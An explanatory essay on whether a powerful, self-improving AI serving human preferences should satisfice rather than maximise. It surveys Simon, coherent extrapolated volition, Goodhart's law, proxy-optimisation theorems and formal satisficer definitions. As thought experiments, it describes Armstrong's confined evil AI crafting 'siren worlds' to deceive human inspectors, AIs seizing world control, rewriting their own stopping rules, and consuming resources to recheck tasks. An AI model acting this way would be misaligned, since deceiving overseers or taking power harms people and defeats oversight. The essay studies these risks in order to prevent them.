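# Satisficing rather than maximising as the goal of a self-improving AI that serves human preferences

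## What it means for an AI to aim for enough

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The word comes from research on how people make decisions. Some writers on AI safety apply it to a very powerful AI that serves human preferences. They say the AI should meet those preferences well enough and then stop, instead of satisfying them as fully as possible.

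Suppose a country gives a highly capable AI the job of securing its people's health and income. One version of the AI works until everyone has sound medical care and enough to live on, and then only maintains those things. Another version tries to increase health and income without limit. Once the clinics run well, it turns to people's diets, then to their dangerous hobbies and choice of careers, because these also affect health and income.

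An AI given a modest task will not necessarily stop when the task is done. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of an AI whose only job is to clean the dust from one room. It might take apart everything in the room to avoid missing a speck. Even if told to spare the furniture, it might use up large shares of the world's resources rechecking its work, because every check slightly reduces the chance of error. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the behaviour people would prefer, in which an AI asked to paint one car pink paints one car pink and then stops.

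### Simon's reason for satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon set out the idea of satisficing in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* and named it in 1956. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), traces it to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds and kept disagreeing about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, managers should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. The Milwaukee managers could not do this because nobody had a measure of what a dollar achieved in either use, and the two sides did not agree on what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a grey city, the other as a place where children played together with adult help.

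Simon concluded that the standard model of rational choice requires too much of people, who would have to know every available option, work out the consequences of each, and compare those consequences on a single consistent scale. In his 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he calls the imaginary person who can do all this "economic man". In Simon's replacement, a person decides how good an option ought to be (the aspiration level), searches through options as they turn up, and takes the first one that reaches that level. Someone selling a house can do this by fixing a price and accepting the first offer that meets it, without estimating what every possible buyer would pay.

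Simon drew on the psychological finding that people raise their aspiration level when good options are plentiful and lower it when they are scarce. He allowed that, in the long run and with the effort of searching included, choosing this way might even be equivalent to choosing optimally. He saw satisficing as a way to make decisions with little information and a reasonable amount of calculation.

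The AI proposal uses Simon's word and his idea of a threshold, but for a different reason. A very powerful AI might be able to find something close to the best option, and the worry is what happens when it does. According to Arbital, very strong optimisation stresses any weaknesses a system has, and milder optimisation might relieve some of that stress. Simon's evidence about managers therefore gives the AI proposal little direct support. His moving aspiration level could even be a hazard, because an AI that raised its threshold after each success would behave much like one that never stops.

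### Utility, proxies and self-improvement

Decision theory supplies the vocabulary for stating the contrast exactly. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it can calculate the act's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

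EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the utility of outcome o. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 0.6 chance of rain. Walking dry with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A maximiser therefore takes the umbrella, while a satisficer with a threshold of 4 finds both acts acceptable and needs some other way to choose between them. The satisficer's slack, meaning the shortfall from the optimum that it may accept, is 1. A satisficer can be defined exactly in several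 ways, and the different versions can behave very differently.

The encyclopedia then changes the utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The three outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the maximiser leaves it. An AI could therefore know exactly how people rank every outcome and still choose wrongly because it misjudged how much better one outcome is than another. The satisficer with a threshold of 4 accepts either act under both sets of numbers. It is less sensitive to this error, but only because its threshold does not choose between the two acts. A threshold also depends on the scale of the utilities. If every utility doubles, the maximiser's choice stays the same, but the satisficer's threshold must double too or it will represent a different level of achievement.

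Nobody can write down the true utility function of a population, so in practice an AI pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In the example of health and income, the proxies might be life expectancy and recorded earnings. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, and others have since extended it to schools, hospitals and research. For example, a hospital that tries to cut its average length of stay may improve that figure by sending patients home too early, which makes their care worse and brings some of them back as emergencies.

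Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an extreme case in which a machine that is extraordinarily good at achieving its goals is told to maximise the satisfaction of human desires. People's actual desires are inconsistent, and one person's often conflict with another's, so a world that caters to all of them may be impossible. The machine could score higher by rewiring human brains so that people feel completely satisfied lying quietly on the ground. Greater ability would not make a machine more moderate. In their account, a machine with the goal of making paperclips has no reason to decide at some point that it has made enough. These thought experiments assume a machine that takes its goal literally and has the power to rewire brains. They show that "satisfy human desires as much as possible" is a dangerous instruction even though it sounds kind.

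The danger grows if the system can improve itself. A self-improving AI can rewrite itself or build successors, and so change how it makes decisions. On the standard account, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, greater ability helps with almost any goal. An AI that could improve itself would therefore do so, and the improved version would be better able to do it again. Salib disputes this, arguing that an AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor that people have to fear a more capable AI, and that most AIs able to improve themselves would choose not to. If the standard account is right, though, people may get only one chance to set the goal. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss the proposal to give the AI the right goal before it grows beyond human control, and most of their paper explains why that goal is so hard to specify. Self-improvement also poses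 a particular problem for satisficing, because a system that can rewrite its decision rule can also rewrite the part that makes it stop.

### What people would want if they knew more

So far "preferences" has meant whatever people happen to want. Many proposals instead use extrapolated preferences, which are what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be. The best-known version is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

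Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Giving Fred box A would not really help him.

Yudkowsky lists several options for a helper who knows where the diamond is, including advising Fred to ask for box B, opening both boxes so that he can look, handing him box B, secretly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Most of these get Fred his diamond, so a score that counts only diamonds would be the same for them, even though they differ a good deal in how much of the choice they leave to Fred.

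In a harder case than one of missing facts, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because the person Fred wishes to be would be horrified by it. This takes far more interpretation than the example of the boxes, and it overrules what Fred sincerely says he wants now.

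Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to everyone. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The last condition matters because people form their views partly by living with others, which extrapolating each person alone would miss. The AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes converge and support one another. The method of extrapolation must also be one that people would endorse.

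A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity can outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement here is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky adds rules on how much agreement an AI needs before it acts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone, however well informed, would want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone.

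Yudkowsky names three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If the best anyone can say is that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition on bananas has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he did not.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument first. At long distance his present self would find the wish incomprehensible.

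Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant. They matter here because a maximiser must assign a number to every outcome. When spread, muddle or distance is large, an extrapolation may not yield a number that anyone has good reason to trust, and optimising hard for it would be unwise.

Yudkowsky does not regard CEV as a goal for the first advanced AI. Arbital's entry calls it "way too challenging" for that purpose. It would give the AI an open-ended mission to carry out on its own, and even a phrase such as "know more" is complicated and depends on value judgements. The entry recommends starting with an AI that performs limited tasks. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky likewise described the complexity of people's real values as "far out of reach for our first try". In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book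 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call the whole topic mostly a distraction for now, arguing that nobody can yet get any particular goal into an AI.

CEV specifies whose wishes should guide the AI. Whether the AI should satisfy those wishes as fully as possible is a separate question, and Yudkowsky's side has answered it in more than one way. Arbital presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence that people can align perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares ask only that the AI solve enough of the problems in human life to make a catastrophically bad result unlikely.

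### The proposal and its questions

The proposal is that a very powerful AI, perhaps one able to rewrite itself, should raise the satisfaction of people's extrapolated preferences to a set threshold and then stop trying to increase it. Researchers have begun to work on related designs. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, for instance, documents a project called SatisfIA, whose agents fulfil goals stated as constraints instead of maximising an objective.

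Satisficing is worth taking seriously partly because many different futures may be good. *Very different, very adequate outcomes* imagines an AI that maximises a mixture of a person's preferences and that person's pleasure. Changing the proportions leads to very different futures, but the essay argues that none of them is really bad. If so, missing the exact optimum might do little harm. But this AI still maximises its goal, so the example supports some tolerance for error in choosing the goal and leaves open whether an AI should stop short of maximising it.

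Slack, which is how far below the optimum an AI may settle, is easy to confuse with room for choice, which is how much people's futures still depend on their own decisions. An AI with a great deal of slack could still assign everyone a good enough job, home and spouse. An AI with no slack could maximise a goal that gives heavy weight to people's own decisions.

There has to be a reason for an AI to stop at enough when it could satisfy people's preferences more fully. Even with such a reason, an AI that can rewrite itself might not keep the goal of satisficing. Someone would also have to decide how far short of the maximum the AI should stop. Stopping too close to it brings back the dangers of maximising, while stopping too early leaves people without things they need. Whatever the threshold, it is also unclear how much people would have left to decide for themselves once an AI had met their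 needs.

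## The argument that imperfectly known preferences should not be maximised

The main reason for making an AI stop at enough is that nobody can tell it exactly what people want. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any statement of human preferences that an AI can act on is only a proxy for the real preferences.
2. Among ordinary outcomes, those that score higher on the proxy are usually better.
3. At the extreme top of the proxy, a higher score no longer means a better outcome, and the top-scoring outcome may be very bad.
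4. A random pick from all the outcomes that score well enough is therefore safer than the outcome with the highest score.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a numerical example in which an AI can give one of three answers to a question. The score it works towards gives a weight of 0.6 to the answer's real acceptability and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature.

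| Answer | How often the AI gives it at first | Real acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At first the AI's answers have an average acceptability of 0.743. Higher scores mostly go with better answers because C is rare, but a maximiser gives C every time, so its average acceptability is only 0.4. If the AI instead accepts any answer that scores at least 0.6, and gives the accepted answers in the same relative proportions as before, it gives A about 96 times in 100 and C the other four. Average acceptability then rises to 0.88, as expected from the argument.

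This result no longer holds if the example changes slightly. If the AI tosses a coin between A and C, the average is 0.65, lower than at the start. If the threshold rises to 0.63, only C passes. A random pick is safe only when bad outcomes with high scores are rare among those it draws from.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used a thought experiment to illustrate how badly a search for the top-scoring future could go. In it, people have confined a secretly evil superintelligent AI so that it can only design future worlds and show them for inspection, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve a world, the plan works perfectly. The AI has to carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show.

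People judge each world by what Armstrong calls their inspection criteria. These include their values, the ways they explore a world, the measures they use to summarise it, and any clever schemes for finding out what is really happening there. These criteria are much simpler than a whole future universe. The AI can therefore look for a siren world, Armstrong's term for a world that passes every check but contains as much suffering as possible where the checks do not reach.

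A crude siren world might use flashes of colour to control the viewer's mind. Armstrong's subtler version looks complicated and frightening at first, with a hint of something worth pursuing. As the inspector looks further, she seems to learn what makes a life worthwhile. Each time she has a doubt, she finds something that settles it and convinces her that the AI understands her values, but the world contains suffering in details too complex for any human mind to follow.

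If the evil AI could design such a world, that world is one of the possible futures, so an unrestricted search through all of them would come across it even if no such AI existed and nobody intended harm. Armstrong took the idea from a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that involved such a search.

Good worlds would also pass inspection, and they may well outnumber siren worlds, which need room both for the suffering and for whatever conceals it. But Armstrong thinks good worlds would still lose to marketing worlds. Everything in a marketing world exists to impress the inspector, and though it has no hidden evil, it may be terrible in every other respect. Its people might spend nearly all their time announcing that they are happy in case someone is watching, which people in a good world would not do.

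He also imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on some measure of a good world. One looks after happy people whom it leaves largely free, and the other controls lifelike puppets that will do anything or appear to feel anything it chooses. The one with the puppets will probably win. Adding checks does not help, because the inspection criteria already include every check people use, and the search selects whatever passes them all.

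Armstrong suggests several ways to avoid this:

- **Satisfice over the criteria.** The AI picks at random among all the worlds that people would judge good, or even great. Siren and marketing worlds are a tiny minority of these.
- **Search a limited number of worlds.** The AI draws some worlds at random and takes the best of them. A small draw is unlikely to include a siren world, but if it is too small it will not include a good one either.
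- **Take the first acceptable world.** A commenter suggested this, and Armstrong agreed that it was better than a limited search. It is also how Simon's house seller chooses an offer.
- **Search only worlds that people could realistically bring about.** People list 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter for the future, such as which charities to support or which of 25 different AIs to switch on. These give 2^25 possible worlds, or about 33 million.

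### How many worlds to search

In the discussion of his essay, Armstrong supposed that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. The AI draws N worlds at random and picks the one that scores highest, which will be a siren world if the draw includes one. The chance of drawing no acceptable world is about e^(−N/10^100), and the chance of drawing a siren world is about N/10^120 as long as N is well below 10^120.

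| Worlds searched | Chance of no acceptable world | Chance of a siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| 10^99 | 90% | 1 in 10^21 |
| 10^100 | 37% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 10^101 | 0.005% | 1 in 10^19 |
| 10^102 | about 4 in 10^44 | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10^120 | practically zero | 63% |

Armstrong suggested searching 10^101 or 10^102 worlds. If ending up with a siren world is as bad as finding nothing acceptable, the best number is about 4.6 × 10^101. If it is a million times as bad, the best number falls only to about 3.2 × 10^101.

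Taking the first world that passes inspection does better still. The chance that it is a siren world is about 1 in 10^20, some 46 times lower than with the best limited search. This method also doesn't require choosing in advance how many worlds to search.

These proportions are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If one world in 10^101 were a siren world, acceptable worlds would be only ten times as common. Even the best limited search would then fail about 28 per cent of the time, and the first world to pass would be a siren world one time in eleven. The calculation also assumes that worlds are drawn at random. An AI that could choose the order of inspection would have the same power as the evil AI in the original story.

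The 25 decisions produce only 33 million possible worlds, rather than an astronomically large number. Armstrong expects this to be too few to include a marketing world, but likely to include an acceptable one because people chose the decisions for their importance. He requires that none of the AIs people might switch on is itself trying to maximise the criteria, since such an AI would build a marketing world once switched on.

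A theorem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how small an error could defeat even this search. In the paper's example, an AI controls two railway switches ahead of two trains. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The AI's proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0, so an AI that maximises the proxy crashes the trains.

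In general, if people regard no state of the world as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can make maximising it catastrophic. With 25 switches, that is one error among 33 million settings. A random pick among high-scoring settings would almost always avoid the bad one, but with only two switches and a threshold of 0.7, it would cause a crash one time in three. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not address how likely training is to produce one.

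### Whether stopping early protects what nobody measures

A commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that asking for less of what the criteria measure does not produce more of what they leave out. Someone who accepts any world that meets the lower standard has no reason to expect more of the unmeasured things without also aiming for them.

The commenter also offered a simple model in which score and real value are unrelated among the worlds that pass. The top-scoring world is then, on average, exactly as good as one picked at random. Since people design the criteria to track real value, the top-scoring world should if anything be better than that. It isn't worse than average just because it differs from the best world.

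Armstrong replied that even one siren world in the search is a problem, because it will get the highest score. This answers the commenter only if siren worlds really do score highest. Another participant gave a reason to expect that they would: a world gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while human biases stay about as easy to exploit, so beyond some point deceiving the inspector becomes the easier way to raise the score. The same participant allowed that the top-scoring world might still be very good.

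*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI whose proxy reward covers only some of the features people care about. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them. If an unrewarded feature is above its minimum, the AI can always reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one. When the AI has maximised its reward, every unrewarded feature is therefore at its minimum.

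The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this does not yet show that people end up worse off. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the AI maximises only happiness. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Maximising happiness raises it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to 0, for a total of about 4.25. People end up worse off if the world began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better off if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

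Neth proves that maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now if the proxy neglects some feature that is currently above its minimum and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The result depends mainly on the second condition, which is plausible for things like freedom or friendship, since few people would give them up entirely for more income.

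The commenter was right that a lower target does not by itself protect unmeasured things, as the same example shows. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3 and the AI stops once happiness reaches 3.5. There are enough resources to leave beauty at 3, for a total of 6.5, close to the best possible total of about 6.64. But beauty does not count towards the AI's goal, so the AI could equally well let it fall to 0 and end with a total of 3.5. Stopping early makes the loss of beauty avoidable, when maximising would have made it certain. Whether the AI avoids it depends on how it reaches the threshold, for instance on whether it changes as little as possible along the way.

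*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy score as the real value plus an error. A top score probably reflects a good outcome if very large errors are rarer than very large real values, but it is probably mostly error if they are more common. The paper argues that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody can write down the real goal, and that the second case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. It concludes that optimisation needs a limit. The uncertainty supports caution, but it also makes the limit hard to set, because people who do not know at what point the proxy stops tracking the real goal cannot be sure that a given threshold lies below it.

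*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a much stronger conclusion. It compares a highly capable AI that maximises a proxy with one that acts without knowing anything about the world or people's preferences. An untrained robot will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world.

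They prove that, under certain assumptions, a proxy safe enough for a very capable maximiser must contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the AI needs in case the first ones are unattainable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest this could be millions or billions of terabytes.

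The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and leave more realistic learning to later work. An AI that could generalise well from what people like might need far less information.

They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information the AI gets, optimising some proxy to some limited degree gives better results than acting in ignorance. The result assumes only that some of the best uninformed ways of acting can turn out better than others. It formally supports the idea of stopping short, although their limit is a penalty for departing from safe default behaviour rather than a threshold. The theorem does not determine how large the penalty should be.

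### An AI that does not care which acceptable world it gets

*Aligned AI Needs Slack* (2022), a short online post whose author labels it half-baked, argues that an AI with a utility function to maximise has no slack, because it aims at one best state of the world among infinitely many. An AI with slack would accept any of a great many states, some of which might also be acceptable to people. The author adds that such an AI would have no incentive to trick its creators.

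One reply considers a completely indifferent AI, whose utility is 3 whatever happens. It has no incentive to trick its creators or to be honest with them. It considers a vast number of possible futures, some good and many bad, and then an unspecified piece of code chooses one. Nobody can say whether the result will be good until someone specifies that code. The same problem arises for any AI with a threshold, because the tie-breaking rule determines which of the outcomes that meet the threshold it chooses. The reply also notes that a single optimum could in principle be very good, so slack is not strictly necessary for a good outcome.

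Another reply is to let people break the ties. The AI would pursue only changes that better satisfy several human preferences at once. Once it could not satisfy any preference better without satisfying another less, it would treat all the remaining possibilities as equal and work with people to choose between them.

People would still have to choose among the possible outcomes. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. If it serves as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers, neither quantity can rise without the other falling. An AI that picked at random among such outcomes could choose that one.

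Their work does support part of the post's intuition, though it concerns how easily people are satisfied rather than how easily the AI is. If people regard many states of the world as perfect, maximising a proxy can lead to catastrophe only if the proxy is wrong about all of those states, and usually about at least one more. People who would be fully happy with many futures are therefore safer under a slightly mistaken maximiser than people who would be happy with only one.

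### Restraint

The argument so far concerns mistakes about what people want. Some writers go further and say that no single set of values, even a good one, should determine the whole future. They call for restraint, which means building AIs that do not pursue scope-sensitive goals, either as ends or as means. A goal is scope-sensitive if an AI can always achieve more of it by affecting more of the world. Examples include maximising profit and producing as much moral good as possible, but not finding a cure for cancer, which an AI can finish.

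One proponent compares two simplified worlds. In the first, AIs do exactly what their operators intend, but they may pursue goals without limit. One AI will probably gain control of everything, and its values will prevail. A few engineers might have chosen those values in a hurry, or they might be the values of a small, selfish group. Even a worldwide democratic process might not find values that everyone shares. In the second, nobody has solved the problem of giving AIs the right goals, but no AI has a limitless goal. No AI therefore has much reason to seize control, and values can keep changing as they always have. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related point by asking whether people today aren't glad that the ancient Greeks never tried to fill the future with people like themselves.

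This argument mainly supports leaving room for choice, which slack alone does not secure. Restraint also works only if it is widespread, since a single unrestrained AI might take control of the restrained ones. The proponent hopes that enough restrained AIs could together prevent this, but concedes that it would probably take more restrained AIs than fully aligned ones.

A critic tested the definition by splitting a limitless goal between two AIs. The first writes a detailed plan for maximising profit, and the second carries it out. Writing a plan is a task with an end, and carrying one out appears to be too, yet together the two AIs maximise profit. Since the definition rules out limitless goals that serve as means, it should exclude the second AI. But someone would have to understand the plan to know that, and a superintelligent planner could write plans that no person can follow.

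The critic also asked about a plan to earn a company exactly 10^100 dollars. This goal has a definite stopping point, but an AI would need to do more than take over the world to get anywhere near it. So a threshold restrains an AI only if the AI can reach it by modest means.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that an AI optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a nearly worthless world, but he denies that anyone has to build an AI whose goals would be good to optimise that hard. He argues that developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely and does not seize power or resist being shut down.

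On Carlsmith's account, such an AI would refuse certain actions because of what they are, much as an honest person might refuse to tell a lie now even if the refusal led to five lies later. He expects such refusals to tolerate more error than a goal about the long-term future. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably in a way no human does, and an AI might likewise refuse to seize power for reasons people would find strange.

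His earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024), add that avoiding flagrantly bad behaviour may not require answers to the questions that extrapolated volition was supposed to settle.

This remedy differs from satisficing because it limits what an AI may do without setting a level at which it has done enough. Carlsmith concedes that some AIs will have to pursue long-term results when people instruct them to, and that these AIs may find harmful routes that no prohibition covers. For example, an AI that will not lie might take over the world without lying. A modest threshold could help, because an AI that needs to achieve less has less reason to look for such routes.

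### If the preferences were known exactly

If an AI somehow knew people's extrapolated preferences exactly, the argument from proxies would fail at its first step. Cross and colleagues' models contain no catastrophic proxy when there is no error. No outcome could be better than the maximum by people's own considered standards, so stopping short of it would only deprive them of something they want.

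But it would be hard to confirm that the knowledge was exact. Cross and colleagues also study a world that can vary continuously, and prove that every test that tolerates any error lets some catastrophic proxy through. Such a proxy can match the real preferences almost everywhere and differ only in a tiny region around the worst possible state. These proxies may be very unlikely, but passing a demanding test would not prove that maximising was safe.

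Where Yudkowsky's spread or muddle is large, there may also be no exact ranking for the AI to know. Even with a perfect ranking, the AI would have to predict the results of its plans. Unless it corrected for errors in those predictions, choosing the plan with the highest predicted value would favour plans whose results it had overestimated.

Even exact knowledge of human preferences would not keep people in charge. Carlsmith argues that an AI with perfectly correct long-term goals would probably still take control of the world, because control would help it achieve them. It would then use that control well by human standards. He reports a strong intuition against installing any AI dictator, however perfect its motives, although one could object that a perfectly benevolent ruler would already have allowed for every reason against its own rule.

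If people would, on reflection, want to go on running their own affairs, their exact preferences include that wish, and an AI that maximised those preferences would have to respect it. If they would be content to hand over control, anyone who still objects is appealing to a moral principle that does not depend on what people want, and adding slack would not settle that disagreement.

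## What exactly a satisficing agent is

Whether a threshold makes an AI safer depends on what the threshold applies to. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is nine. People use "satisficer" for at least five rules that such an agent could follow, and three of them describe maximisers with an unusual goal.

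| Agent | What it does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Search satisficer | Considers options in some order and takes the first that is good enough | Take x_k for the smallest k with u(x_k) ≥ t |
| Expectation satisficer | Accepts any option whose expected utility reaches the threshold | Accept if E[U] ≥ t |
| Capped maximiser | Maximises utility but counts nothing above the threshold | Maximise E[min(U, t)] |
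| Chance maximiser | Makes it as likely as possible that utility reaches the threshold | Maximise P(U ≥ t) |
| Band maximiser | Makes it as likely as possible that utility is neither too low nor too high | Maximise P(q ≤ U ≤ r) |

Here u(x) is the score the agent gives to option x, U is the utility of the outcome, t is the threshold, and q and r are the limits of the band. E stands for expected value and P for probability.

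The search satisficer is closest to Simon's house seller, and *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives it as a standard definition. Armstrong uses "satisficer" to mean the expectation satisficer. Readers of his post suggested that a cap or a band is closer to what people usually have in mind.

### The paperclip gambles

Suppose the agents face the options below. A failed gamble yields no paperclips, and the band covers nine or ten.

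| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, capped at 9 | Chance of at least 9 | Chance of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 | 10 | 9 in 10^100 | 1 in 10^100 | 0 |
| 90% chance of 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% chance of 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million for certain | 1,000,000 | 9 | 100% | 0 |

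The expectation satisficer accepts the guaranteed nine paperclips, the 90 per cent chance of ten and the 1 in 10^100 gamble, and has no preference among them, even though the last will almost certainly leave it with nothing. A search satisficer that scores options by expected paperclips accepts the same three and takes whichever it considers first. The capped, chance and band maximisers all choose the guaranteed nine over either gamble.

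They choose differently when offered either a guaranteed eight or a 50 per cent chance of nine. The capped maximiser takes the eight, while the chance and band maximisers gamble because their rules value eight no more than zero. A chance or band maximiser looking after a population's health would risk a disaster whenever the safe plan fell slightly short of the target.

The agents also differ in how they treat an offer of a million paperclips. The capped and chance maximisers value it the same as nine, so they have no reason to overshoot or to avoid overshooting. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that gathers resources and should not take more than it needs, because others need them too. They argue that making extra resources worth less and less is not enough, since the agent would still try to maximise. They suggest a utility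 that falls once the agent has enough, such as −|t − U|, which is highest when the agent hits the target exactly.

### Averaging before or after applying the threshold

Vamplew and colleagues also distinguish between applying such a function to each possible outcome and applying it to the average outcome. Suppose the target is nine and an outcome loses one point for each paperclip it is above or below the target. If the agent scores each outcome and then averages the scores, the certain nine gets 0, the 90 per cent chance of ten gets −1.8, and the 1 in 10^100 gamble gets about −19. If it averages the paperclips first and then scores the average, the results are 0, 0 and −1, so the 1 in 10^100 gamble scores the same as a certain eight.

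They recommend applying the threshold to the average outcome when people care about results over many repetitions, and to each outcome when every run matters. A factory, for example, can make up for a bad day with a good one. An AI that affects a whole population's future will not get many repetitions, so it should apply the threshold to each outcome.

Armstrong later studied an agent that keeps its expected utility within a band, q ≤ E[U] ≤ r, in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017). Unlike the band maximiser, this agent accepts the 1 in 10^100 gamble, whose expected value of ten lies inside the band. It also accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million paperclips. Armstrong acknowledged in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) that the band does not stop an agent from mixing an extreme plan with a useless one so that the average falls inside the band.

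### Why some agents never stop counting

The expectation satisficer's one advantage is that it can stop. Armstrong points out that it meets its goal once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips. The other agents that score each outcome may never stop.

Suppose the chance maximiser has made nine paperclips and assigns a one-in-a-million chance to having miscounted. Like Salib's room-cleaning AI, it always has a reason to check again, because if a paperclip is missing it can make another. Each check improves its chance of success only slightly, but its rule does not account for the time and resources that counting takes. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose goal is only ten paperclips but which may turn most of the world's resources into infrastructure to make sure it has them.

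The capped and chance maximisers could also make thousands of spare paperclips as insurance. The band maximiser cannot do that without leaving its band, but it can still recount its paperclips. An AI that maximised the chance that everyone had sound medical care would likewise have a reason to keep examining people who felt well.

Adding an effort penalty or a deadline to the goal gives the capped maximiser a reason to stop recounting, which the threshold alone does not. If each recount lowers its score by a billionth of a paperclip, it stops when the chance of finding one missing falls below one in a billion, which still allows a great deal of counting. A deadline works if paperclips made after it do not count, because the agent could no longer make up a shortfall it found later.

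### Choosing between acceptable options

The expectation satisficer's rule only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable. Bending nine pieces of wire is acceptable, and so is building a machine that copies itself and makes paperclips for ever. A maximiser rarely faces an exact tie, but a satisficer faces one whenever two options are acceptable, so its behaviour is undefined until someone adds a tie-breaking rule.

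An agent that always takes the acceptable option with the highest expected utility is a maximiser, because the best option meets the threshold whenever any option does. For the same reason, a maximiser's choices never conflict with a satisficer's threshold.

A reader of Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) proposed a rule of least effort instead. The agent minimises n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ t, where n(x) measures the effort and harmful side effects of option x. To adjust the light in a room, it would move the curtains rather than launch a satellite to block the sun. Another reader objected that this assumes harm takes effort, when dumping waste in a river, for example, is usually easier than treating it. The measure n has to include such harms, and the agent then minimises a proxy that leaves some of them out. Armstrong agreed that the problem was harm that takes little effort,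 and said he was trying to penalise it directly.

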